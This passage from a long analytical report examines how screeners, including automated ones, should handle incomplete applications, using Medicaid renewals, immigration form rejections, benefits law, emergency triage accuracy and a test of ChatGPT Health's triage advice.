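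Some applicants know the answer but are afraid to give it. A tenant may worry that the landlord will learn who else lives in the home, or that a statement about cash wages will reach the tax office. The very slightly higher drop-out on contraception suggests that private subjects themselves deter some people. A program can reduce this reluctance by explaining why it needs the fact and who will see it, and by postponing sensitive questions until the answer could change the decision.

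Answering many questions and then being turned away is also a burden. One user of Justice Connect's tool suggested that it should "not ask so many questions if you can't help people in the end". Asking early about facts that can rule out a case, such as the address, spares ineligible applicants the rest of the form.

An "I don't know" or "I'd rather not say" button helps with several of these problems because it gives tenants who would otherwise not reply a way to answer. If half of them press it, the screener can send them to a reviewer at once instead of waiting for the deadline. If it still rejects the other half, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6, or 0.75. That is much lower than the 1.30 without the button, but still slightly higher than the loss from giving every tenant an interview without asking anything.

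## Rejecting incomplete cases by default

The simplest way to deal with an incomplete case is default rejection, either as soon as the screener finds a gap or after a question goes unanswered. For the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying, rejecting has an expected loss of 6, compared with 0.5 for a review. The policy still has serious arguments in its favour, which rest on four premises:

1. The applicant is best placed to supply the missing fact.
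2. A firm rule encourages people to complete their files and leaves nothing to gain from hiding an awkward fact.
3. Places are scarce, so accepting someone on a guess may shut out a person who has proved their case.
4. The refusal is not final, because the applicant can come back with the missing fact.

If all four are true, default rejection costs a qualified applicant little more than a second form and protects everyone else in the queue.

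### Whether the applicant can supply the fact

Some facts are known only to the applicant, such as where an injury happened, but public bodies often hold records of income, addresses and other benefits. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, has tested the first premise on a large scale.

During the pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid. In spring 2023 they began to check eligibility again, a process known as "unwinding". *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the steps. A state first looks at information it already has, such as income records from food benefits, and must renew coverage if that is enough. Otherwise it asks the enrollee. If the enrollee doesn't answer in time, the state must end coverage, which is a rejection by default known as a procedural disenrollment.

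More than 60% of renewals needed nothing from the enrollee, but the share ranged from 7% in one state to almost 100% in another. Whether people had to prove anything therefore depended heavily on how their state used its own records.

The premise also depends on the question reaching the applicant. *Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025) reports a randomised trial of outreach to enrollees nearing their renewal deadline, in which more than 20% of the addresses or phone numbers were potentially wrong.

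### Nineteen million procedural terminations

By September 2024, states had completed 89 million Medicaid renewal checks and ended coverage for 26.8 million people. About 70% of these terminations, nearly 19 million, were procedural. Soni and Blackburn (2025), in *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal*, point out that nobody knows how many of these people still qualified, because the states never determined whether they did.

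Indirect evidence suggests that many people who lost coverage for procedural reasons were still eligible. GAO cites a federal estimate that about 52% of Latino people and 40% of white non-Latino people who lost coverage would still be eligible. That estimate includes people whom states found ineligible, so the share was probably higher among those removed for procedural reasons.

People who have both Medicare and Medicaid often live on fixed incomes that are unlikely to rise above Medicaid's income limit. Yet almost one in seven of them went without Medicaid for a month or more during the unwinding, according to the Institute for Health Policy Innovation's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped*.

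Soni and Blackburn used a national survey that included 2,190 adults who had tried to stay in Medicaid but could not complete the renewal. These adults had an average household income of 189% of the federal poverty level, close to the 185% of current enrollees and well below the 260% of people who had left for other reasons. This is what one would expect if many of those who could not complete the renewal were eligible, though it doesn't prove that they were.

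The same survey also gives some support to default rejection. Among former enrollees, 52.6% said they no longer qualified and 20.7% had chosen to leave. Only 13.5% had tried to renew and failed, although states recorded about 70% of terminations as procedural. Soni and Blackburn warn that the survey undercounts procedural losses. Still, the gap between 13.5% and 70% is wide enough to suggest that many people who did not answer the state's letter had no reason to.

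With the costs in the tenant example, however, rejecting silent applicants is better than reviewing their cases only if fewer than 2.5% of them qualify. Nothing in the Medicaid evidence suggests a share that low.

States could also choose a different fallback. Maine paused procedural terminations from August 2023 to August 2024 and ended coverage in only 8% of its completed checks, the lowest share in the country. Montana had the highest, at 53%. Maine's figure doesn't show that the other 92% qualified, because it leaves out most people whose eligibility the state could not determine. During a pause, the state keeps paying for some people who don't qualify, but sick people stay insured while the state looks for the missing facts.

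### A rule against blank fields

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) tried a stricter version. According to an agency statement reprinted by LexisNexis (2021), it began rejecting certain forms in October 2019 if any field was blank. Such a rule ignores whether the missing information could change the decision. It could reject a form because an applicant with no middle name left that field blank, even though no entry there would affect the claim.

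The agency applied the policy to asylum applications and to petitions for U visas, which are for crime victims who help the police. *Vangala v. USCIS*, a guide to the lawsuit by the immigrant rights group NWIRP, gives totals of 43,501 rejected asylum forms and 17,000 rejected U visa forms up to December 22, 2020. There may be other rejected forms that the agency could not identify, according to the settlement, which NWIRP also published.

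USCIS rejected these forms at intake, so we can't tell from the totals how many applicants would have qualified. We also can't tell whether people learned to fill in every field, as we would expect if the second premise is true, because the totals give a single figure for the whole period.

The agency gave up the policy under pressure from the lawsuit. It agreed to stop these rejections from December 28, 2020, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Featured Issue* page. It returned to its earlier criteria for all forms in April 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The settlement that July let applicants recover their original filing dates, but this remedy still depended on their receiving a notice and resubmitting their forms within a year.

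Rejecting incomplete cases by default is appealing to automate because software can detect an empty field instantly and almost without error. A screener built this way would be very accurate at identifying missing information, but it could still reject cases that should be accepted.

### Whether a firm rule deters withholding

If a screener accepts every tenant who leaves the income question blank, tenants above the income ceiling do best to leave it blank. Default rejection removes that advantage, but so does holding the case until the tenant reports their income. Either policy is enough to deter withholding, because a tenant can no longer get a place by leaving the question blank. Rejection also adds a penalty that falls mainly on people who couldn't answer.

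Strategic withholding is a stronger objection to accepting tenants who don't reply, which was one of the better fallbacks in the earlier calculation of non-response. In the worst case, every unqualified tenant would learn to stay silent, and the expected loss from asking would rise from 0.24 to 0.80 (0.1 + 0.7 × 1). That is still lower than the 1.30 for rejecting silent tenants. Tenants who hide their income would gain only an interview, where staff would ask about it again.

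If passing the screen gives the applicant the benefit itself, there is no later check. With a loss of 20 for each wrong acceptance, the same behaviour would raise the expected loss to 14.1. Such a program should not accept unanswered cases, but it can still hold or review them.

People may also withhold facts that would help them. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes a questionnaire that Los Angeles has used to score homeless people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more gives priority for permanent supportive housing. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reports that the questions include whether the person has used drugs or talked to the police after witnessing a crime. The score is meant to rise with risk, so someone who hides a risk out of shame or fear can lose priority for housing.

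*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a US county where officials saw this danger. They thought answers to the county's housing questionnaire might be inaccurate because the questions were so sensitive. The county later introduced an algorithm to allocate housing.

A rule that rejects blanks can make answers to sensitive questions less reliable. An applicant who doesn't want to discuss drug use can tick "no" to avoid rejection. The file is then complete but false, and the screener has no sign that anything is wrong. If the applicant could leave the question blank or choose "I'd rather not say", a caseworker would at least know where to ask again in private.

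### When places are scarce

In the tenant example, a wrong acceptance wastes an interview and counts as a loss of 1. If places are scarce, a wrong acceptance may instead take a place from a qualified person, who then suffers the same harm as someone wrongly turned away. In that case, each mistake counts as a loss of 20. The table shows the effect on the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying, again assuming that 20% of tenants don't answer questions.

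| Action | Expected loss if a wrong acceptance costs 1 | Expected loss if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Accept | 0.70 | 14.00 |
| Review | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask, and reject if there is no answer | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Ask, and accept if there is no answer | 0.24 | 2.90 |
| Ask, and review if there is no answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Scarcity makes the expected loss from rejecting this tenant lower than the loss from accepting them, so a program that can only accept or reject should reject. But a review still has a much lower expected loss than either, even if the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified tenants, which would raise the expected loss from a review to 1.2.

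Scarcity is a reason to check more people before accepting them, but not to reject more people unchecked. If a review is assigned a loss of 0.5, scarcity raises the chance of qualifying required for acceptance without review from 50% to 97.5%. The threshold for rejection without review stays at 2.5%, because it depends only on the losses assigned to a wrong denial and a review.

Rejecting this tenant would be better than a review only if the review cost more than 6. That can happen if the queue is so long that nobody opens the case before Friday. An immediate refusal then has the advantage of letting the tenant start looking for help elsewhere. But an automated question needs no reviewer, so a program with no staff to spare can still ask before it rejects.

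A defender of default rejection could reply that the calculation overstates the harm of a wrong denial. If the program is full, the refused tenant's place goes to someone else. Suppose that person has a complete file, certainly qualifies and would lose just as much without help. A review could then only change which of two qualified people gets the place, and the program would have spent 0.5 for nothing.

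This reply is correct if the two groups have equal needs. But suppose a qualified tenant with an incomplete file would lose 30 without help, compared with 20 for the person who would otherwise get the place. A review has a 30% chance of finding that tenant, which would save 10, so it saves 3 on average and costs 0.5. It is worthwhile once the difference in need exceeds about 1.7, or 8% of the other person's loss. The scarcity argument therefore depends on whether qualified people with incomplete files tend to have greater needs than those who would otherwise get the places.

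### Who leaves gaps

Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the people or their circumstances. If gaps depend only on facts that the file contains, such as age, the data are "missing at random". If gaps depend on the missing fact itself, as when people with irregular incomes skip the income question, the data are "missing not at random". A screener can correct for data missing at random with the facts it has, but correcting for data missing not at random requires outside evidence about the people who didn't answer.

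Economists have a theory that non-random gaps are useful. Paperwork takes effort, so people who don't need a benefit won't bother, and those who complete the form will be the ones who value the benefit most. If this were right, rejecting incomplete cases by default would help a program reach the neediest people.

Myerson and colleagues tested this idea in a trial. They arranged phone calls offering enrollees free help with their renewal, following a postcard or text message. The calls raised the renewal rate by 1 percentage point overall, by 2 points among children and people with chronic disease, and by 4 points among tribal members. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers explain that the help simplified the process without changing anyone's eligibility. The additional people who renewed therefore qualified and would otherwise have lost their coverage. Many of them were ill,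 so they probably needed insurance.

But the effect is small. The earlier version reports a 1.5% increase over the control group, which implies that about a third of that group didn't renew. The call got only about one in 33 such people to renew. Some of the others no longer qualified, and some never received the call. The trial shows that paperwork removes eligible people, but not that most of the people removed are eligible.

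The survey that Soni and Blackburn used shows who has trouble with renewal. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, they compared people who couldn't complete the process with current enrollees:

| Problem reported | Current enrollees | Difference for those who couldn't renew |
|---|---|---|
| High anxiety | 20.5% | +3.3 points |
| High depression | 14.0% | +2.5 points |
| A lot of difficulty remembering | 11.0% | +1.4 points |
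| A lot of difficulty seeing | 6.2% | +2.0 points |
| A lot of difficulty hearing | 2.9% | +1.1 points |
| Often not enough to eat | 7.1% | +3.6 points |

The survey took place after these people had lost their coverage, and the loss may have caused some of the anxiety and hunger. It is less likely to have damaged their sight or hearing, and problems with either can make it hard to read a letter or complete a phone interview. However, people who couldn't renew were slightly less likely to have difficulty walking.

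The published counts also imply that about 2.0% of Black respondents and 2.1% of Hispanic respondents had tried and failed to renew, compared with 1.3% of white respondents. CIDRAP reports that an earlier study of the same survey found that Black and Hispanic adults had double the risk of losing Medicaid.

Help with forms seems to matter too. From April to December 2023, only 3% of people who received care at home or in the community lost full Medicaid coverage, compared with 18% of all enrollees. Federal officials told GAO that people in this group are more likely to have someone to help with the forms, although their eligibility also changes less often. Maryland found places where many Hispanic residents were losing coverage for procedural reasons and advertised there on Spanish-language radio.

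If the records of past decisions label procedural terminations only as "denied", a screener trained on them will wrongly learn that people with gaps in their files don't qualify. A program should therefore record default rejections separately and leave them out of any training data about eligibility.

### Whether people come back

Reapplying can greatly reduce the harm of a wrong denial, but only if people do it in time. If half of the qualified tenants reapply before the eviction, the expected loss from rejecting the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying falls from 6 to 3. About 92% would have to reapply to bring it down to 0.5, the loss from a review, even if reapplying itself added no loss.

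Estimates of how many people return to Medicaid vary widely:

- GAO reports that about 14% of people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were enrolled again by March 2024.
- Among people who had both Medicare and Medicaid, fewer than a third of those who lost Medicaid returned within six months.
- About half of the people in a survey by the health policy organisation KFF said they had regained Medicaid, according to ABC17 News' *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year*. Nearly a quarter of the adults were uninsured.

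These figures cover different groups and periods, and they include people who no longer qualified or had found other insurance, so they don't measure how many eligible people return. But none is close to 92%, and a patient who returns after six months may have missed treatment.

Repeated applications also cost the program money. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* puts the cost at up to $500 each time someone loses and regains Medicaid. It notes that from 2027, renewals will take place every six months instead of every twelve, which will give people more chances to miss a deadline.

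Some rejected applicants cannot reapply in time. According to a statement published by LexisNexis, many asylum and U visa applicants or their relatives would have missed legal deadlines and become ineligible without the settlement over blank fields. The tenant who has to leave on Friday similarly has little time to reapply.

Applicants also need to know what to correct. The Los Angeles Times describes a woman whose vulnerability score was too low for housing. She kept asking her case manager why, but he didn't know. Applicants have a much better chance if they learn from the refusal which fact is missing and how to supply it.

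### What the law requires before a refusal

American credit rules limit default rejection. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, covers applications that lack information the applicant could provide. The lender must send either a decision or a notice of incompleteness within 30 days. The notice must specify the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will stop considering the application if the information doesn't arrive by then.

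A lender may also deny the application as incomplete without sending this notice first, but only if it lacks enough data to decide. If it has enough, it may decide the case but can't give incompleteness as the reason for a denial. This resembles the distinction between determinable and undeterminable cases. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* adds that lenders must use reasonable diligence to collect what they need, for example by promptly requesting a credit report.

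The food benefits rule, 7 CFR 273.2, requires more of the agency. It allows a household to file an application with only a name, an address and a signature. It also distinguishes refusing to cooperate from failing to cooperate. The agency can deny an application for refusal only if the household is able to cooperate and clearly shows that it won't. Missing an interview doesn't count as refusal. If there is any doubt about whether the household has refused, the agency must help it instead of denying the application on this ground.

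| | Credit | Food benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed to apply | Set by the lender | Name, address and signature |
| Help with missing facts | Reasonable diligence in collecting them | An offer of help with the form and the proof |
| Time to reply | A reasonable period | At least 10 days for missing proof |
| Late answers | The lender may require a new application | The agency usually reopens the case if the household acts within 60 days of filing |

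Lenders have more freedom, perhaps because a refused borrower can try another lender, while a household refused food benefits has no other agency to apply to.

The food benefits rule still allows default rejection eventually. A household that misses its interview and makes no further contact is denied on the 30th day and has to apply again. If proof is missing, the state may set a limit shorter than 60 days. A late household that later qualifies also loses its benefits for the month it applied.

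The fallback favours the applicant in one situation. The agency must give immigrants at least 10 days to produce documents about their status. If that period runs past the 30th day after the application, the agency must provide benefits in the meantime if the household is otherwise eligible.

The agency also has to work out who caused a delay. If it never offered help or didn't allow enough time, the delay is its fault, and it must generally keep the application open. The screener therefore has to log what it asked, when and how it sent the question, and whether it offered help, because a record of "no response" alone doesn't show who caused the delay.

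## What undertriage costs in emergency medicine

Emergency departments rarely refuse patients, but they decide who waits. Undertriage happens when the triage nurse rates a patient's case as less urgent than it is. The patient then waits behind people who need help less, and in some illnesses the wait can do as much harm as a refusal. Undertriage is therefore a close medical counterpart to a wrong denial, and researchers have measured it in millions of cases.

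Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse answers up to four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
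3. How many types of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Is the heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level dangerous? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

### How often trained nurses misjudge urgency

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked the triage levels nurses gave in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Northern California emergency departments against the care each patient then received. The table simplifies their definitions. "Critical intervention" covers the top two of four tiers on their list of urgent treatments and events, such as a breathing machine or certain emergency drugs.

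| Level given | Undertriage if the patient | Overtriage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical intervention |
| 2 | Had a top-tier intervention, such as a breathing machine within an hour of arrival | Used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | Had any critical intervention | Used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | Used more than one type of resource, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | Used no resources |
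| 5 | Used any resource, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | Not possible |

By these definitions, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, with undertriage in 3.3% and overtriage in 28.9%. If we count only larger errors, such as a level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention or a level 2 patient who used no resources, undertriage falls to 1.1% and overtriage to 7.0%.

Undertriage looks rare partly because most visits are not critical. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who had a critical intervention. The roughly one in three they missed included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients with septic shock who needed a breathing tube. *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 510,777 patients that suggests better performance, with the ESI identifying 81.8% of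 critically ill adults, judged by early death or admission to intensive care.

The definitions also rely on hindsight. Suppose a nurse gives level 2 to a patient with a sudden, severe headache, and a brain scan is normal. If the patient needs nothing else, the visit counts as overtriage, although the nurse was right to worry. Sax and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients afterwards, and they excluded people who left before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have given up waiting. The hospitals also used version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

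After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than white patients. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) found that at one American hospital, patients aged 80 or over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care as adults under 65 with the same ESI level. A level 3 rating is therefore less reassuring for an 85-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

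### When a reading is missing

Some triage errors may start with missing information. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the treating doctor entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit. Compared with patients whose recorded oxygen level was normal, those with no recorded level had 2.81 times the odds of undertriage to level 3, and those with a severely low level had 2.18 times the odds.

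Doctors thought that 5.8% of all level 3 patients should have had a more urgent level. Applying an odds ratio of 2.81 to that rate gives roughly 15% for patients without a reading. This estimate is uncertain because the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.23 to 5.74. Missing blood pressure, breathing rate and pain scores showed no such link with undertriage to level 3.

The missing oxygen reading may be a result of the error rather than its cause, because a nurse who has already decided that a patient looks well may skip the measurement. A finger sensor can also fail when circulation is poor, so a missing reading may itself be a sign of illness. In either case, it would be dangerous for a screener to treat a blank oxygen field as normal.

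The Emergency Nurses Association asks for vital signs only where they could change the triage level. An unresponsive patient is level 1 whatever the vital signs are, so staff should assign the level and start treatment without waiting for them. For patients who otherwise appear to be level 3, 4 or 5, the nurse must take a full set. An alert elderly patient who complains of dizziness may have a heart rate of 32 or 180, either of which means level 1.

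Even a normal reading can mislead a nurse who doesn't know which drugs the patient takes. Beta blockers, for example, can keep the heart rate down in someone who is seriously ill. In the Californian data, nearly 12,000 patients rated level 3 needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of them were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such drugs at triage. Software could often find them in the patient's record without asking a question.

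Emergency dispatchers cannot take measurements by telephone, and callers may not know the answers to their questions. In Denmark, dispatchers can record the reason for a call as "unclear problem", but they must still choose a level of urgency. In *Survival of the fastest?*, Møller, Jensen and colleagues (2024) examined injured patients from one Danish region who reached a major trauma centre. Dispatchers had recorded "unclear problem" for 6.0% of those who went to a local hospital first and 1.9% of those who went directly to the trauma centre. This would be consistent with unclear calls getting a weaker response, but the percentages represent only 15 and seven people.

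Under one ESI rule, an unknown fact can raise a patient's urgency rating. Nurses should consider level 2 or 3 for a feverish child aged three months or older if the fever has no obvious source.

Researchers sometimes build the opposite assumption into their software. In *Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage*, Inokuchi, Iwagami and colleagues (2022) coded every unrecorded illness as absent in data from a Japanese service that sends doctors to callers' homes. Of the callers whom nurses had rated as needing care within one or six hours, 1.9% turned out to need an ambulance. The service did not send doctors to callers with less urgent ratings, so the researchers could not count undertriage among them.

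### What delays undertriage brings

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients who had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or a severe type of heart attack, all of which need fast treatment. By the researchers' definitions, nurses undertriaged 36.7% of these patients. The table gives average times in minutes, adjusted for factors such as age, other illnesses, vital signs and main complaint.

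| Condition and step | Correct triage | Undertriage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage: order for a CT scan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Brain haemorrhage: order for blood pressure drugs | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
| Brain haemorrhage: total stay in the department | 142.6 | 150.3 | 7.7 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a CT scan | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a beta blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
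| Aortic dissection: total stay in the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |

The difference in total stay for brain haemorrhage could be due to chance, and Sax and colleagues doubt that a 2.4-minute delay in ordering a scan matters clinically. The extra hour for aortic dissection is more worrying. Earlier studies put the death rate at 0.5–2% per hour after symptoms begin when the tear is near the heart. If 64 minutes of delay carried that risk, it would cause roughly 5 to 20 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients. Sax and colleagues did not measure deaths, so this is only a rough indication of the possible harm.

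The triage level may not explain the whole delay. Fewer than half of the patients with brain haemorrhage complained mainly of a headache, and fewer than half of those with aortic dissection complained mainly of chest pain. An unusual case can mislead the nurse and then the doctor, who might be slow to order a scan whatever level the nurse chose.

For heart attacks, the time to the key tests differed by less than a minute between the two groups. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for rapid electrocardiograms, and the median time to order one was under five minutes in both groups. The test provides the decisive information so early that a wrong triage level has little time to cause a delay. However, fast treatment itself helped put patients in the undertriaged group, which weakens the comparison. Patients who reached the heart catheter laboratory within an hour counted as undertriaged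 unless they had been assigned level 1.

### Whether undertriage costs lives

In trauma care, undertriage usually means that a severely injured patient does not get a specialist trauma team or goes to a hospital without the full range of specialists. Most studies define severe injury as an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. The score is the sum of the squared severity grades of the three worst-injured body regions, so staff can calculate it only after diagnosing the injuries.

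*The Norwegian national trauma registry* (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025) reports that in Norway in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) had no trauma team to meet them on arrival. Of these 254 patients, 38 died (15%). All but two of the dead were over 64, and all but one had been hurt in a low-energy fall. Frailty makes such injuries both easier to underestimate and more likely to kill, so some of these patients would probably have died even with a trauma team.

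These figures exist only because hospitals look for the patients they missed. Ringdal and colleagues report that 28 of Norway's 38 trauma hospitals search for these patients systematically, seven search less thoroughly and three do not search.

In *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients*, Waalwijk, Lokerman and colleagues (2022) tested whether transferring undertriaged patients to a higher-level trauma centre reduces deaths. Ambulances in eight Dutch regions had taken 1,065 severely injured patients to lower-level centres, which later transferred 322 of them. After adjustment, the transferred patients were 35% less likely to die within 30 days, and 74% less likely to die within 24 hours, than those who were not transferred.

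Transfer could plausibly have improved survival, because only the higher-level centres offered brain surgery around the clock, and 40 of the transferred patients had an emergency operation to open the skull. But patients had to survive long enough to make the journey, and those transferred took a median of about four hours to reach the higher-level centre. Doctors may also have chosen patients who were stable enough to travel. Leaving out deaths in the emergency department barely changed the 30-day result, but it does not remove these problems.

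Such comparisons can be misleading, as the Danish data show. Møller and colleagues had data only on people who reached a major trauma centre, so anyone who died at a local hospital before transfer is missing. Patients who went to a local hospital first took almost five hours to reach a major centre, compared with about an hour and a half for those who went directly. Their 30-day survival rate was higher, at 92.7% compared with 87.0%, but because of the missing deaths this does not show that delay is beneficial.

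Other evidence is mixed. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* cites research in which severely injured patients taken directly to a trauma centre were 30% less likely to die within 48 hours than those taken elsewhere. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* found no higher 48-hour mortality after undertriage in 12 top-level German centres, but the group was small. The specialists were also already in the building, so the missing team alert may have been easier to correct, and undertriage probably does most harm where nobody can correct it quickly.

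### What the trauma targets say about the two errors

The American College of Surgeons' trauma committee suggests limits of 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage. The Dutch limit for undertriage is 10%. These limits would have trauma systems accept many unnecessary alerts to avoid missing a severely injured patient. Few places come close to meeting them in practice. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which undertriage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and overtriage from 19% to 79%.

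Dividing 35 by 5 does not show that a missed patient is seven times as bad as an unnecessary alert, because the two rates are shares of different groups. Undertriage is usually a share of all severely injured patients, while overtriage is a share of all the patients for whom a team turned out. Swedish figures from *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* show how much the choice of group matters.

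| | Full trauma team | No full team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Not severely injured | 107 | 987 | 1,094 |
| Total | 150 | 1,037 | 1,187 |

The 50 missed patients are 53.8% of the severely injured, more than ten times the American limit. They are also 4.8% of the patients who did not get a full team, a figure that would appear to meet the limit. The 107 overtriaged patients are 71.3% of team alerts but only 9.8% of the patients without severe injuries. Anyone who compares two screeners therefore needs the four counts, or at least the definition behind each percentage.

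Suppose a trauma system operates exactly at both American limits and receives 100 severely injured patients. It misses five and alerts a trauma team for the other 95. Those 95 alerts are 65% of the total, so the system issues about 146 alerts, about 51 of them unnecessary. The limits therefore allow about ten unnecessary alerts for each missed patient.

The cost ratio still differs from that, because it depends on how many unnecessary alerts managers would accept to avoid missing one more severely injured patient. Suppose they reject a looser rule that would catch one more such patient but cause 30 more unnecessary alerts. They are then treating a missed patient as less than 30 times as bad as an unnecessary alert. If they also reject a stricter rule that would avoid 15 unnecessary alerts but miss one more patient, they are treating a missed patient as more than 15 times as bad.

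### What overtriage costs other patients

In a full emergency department, an overtriaged patient can take a bed, a nurse's time or a place in the scanner queue from someone who is sicker. Sax and colleagues cite research linking long waits to higher risks of death and hospital admission. Hinson and colleagues argue that the indirect harm from overtriage may equal the harm from undertriage.

The Californian data make this plausible, with almost nine overtriaged visits for every undertriaged one. Overtriage would do more harm in total unless the average undertriaged visit was about nine times as harmful as the average overtriaged one. However, neither study measured how much crowding overtriage causes, and staff shortages and patients waiting for ward beds also cause crowding.

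Overtriage also makes the ratings less useful. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied 78,411 visits by children with mental health or behavioural problems. Nurses assigned level 2 to 83.5% of these visits. When nearly everyone has the same level, staff have to use their own judgement to decide who goes first, which can introduce bias.

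Hoffmann and colleagues classed 57% of the visits with complete data as overtriaged and 8% as undertriaged, but the 57% is probably too high. They treated an unrecorded oxygen level, pain score or consciousness score as no sign of urgency, and they did not count suicide risk. A suicidal teenager with normal readings who needed no emergency drugs would count as overtriaged at level 2, even though the ESI handbook recommends that level for children who are a danger to themselves.

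Raising every patient's urgency rating is not a workable solution to undertriage. Sax and colleagues point out that a department would be overwhelmed if it tried to avoid undertriage in every patient who might have a brain haemorrhage or aortic dissection. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to lower ratings to match the number of free beds when a department is crowded, and calls the practice dangerous. If a level 2 patient keeps that rating while waiting for a bed, staff can see that someone at high risk is waiting. An AI screener should likewise record how urgent a case is before it considers the length of the queue.

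## How AI triage tools act on thin information

A triage nurse can take a pulse and see how hard a patient is breathing, but a chatbot may receive only a few typed sentences. It has to judge the urgency from those or find out more. Most tests of AI triage require the model to choose an urgency level without asking questions or passing the case to a person.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can advise people how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions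 varied the patient's race and sex, remarks from friends or family about how serious the problem was, and obstacles to care such as a lack of transport.

In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

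Only four vignettes were unambiguous emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without added findings. ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 33 of 64 responses to them (52%), always by advising a visit within 24–48 hours. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it undertriaged in none of 128 responses. The 52% rate is therefore based on only two conditions and can't be generalized to all emergencies.

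The added findings greatly improved triage for patients who were not very ill. Among vignettes with a single correct level, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, and overtriage of nonurgent cases fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. Some of that overtriage seems a reasonable response to missing information. When a man with a sore throat reported a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, ChatGPT Health told him to stay at home in all 16 variants. Without those results, it sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16, often to be tested for strep. Physicians had labeled both versions home care, so sending him to a doctor counted as an error, although the missing result could have changed the decision.

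Adding findings did not improve the triage of emergencies. Undertriage was 46.9% with symptoms only and 56.2% with added findings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the published counts, undertriage of the asthma patient fell slightly, from 15 of 16 responses to 13. For the patient with ketoacidosis, it rose from none to five, and in one of those five ChatGPT Health described his normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring, although neither value rules out ketoacidosis.

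In a vignette about suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only his thoughts, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results. The tests had no bearing on his risk of suicide. A screener can do worse with more information if it treats irrelevant normal results as reassuring.

### What a forced choice leaves out

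In their test, Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask a clarifying question, so that they could score its answers unambiguously. They acknowledge that this format can't capture advice that covers several possibilities.

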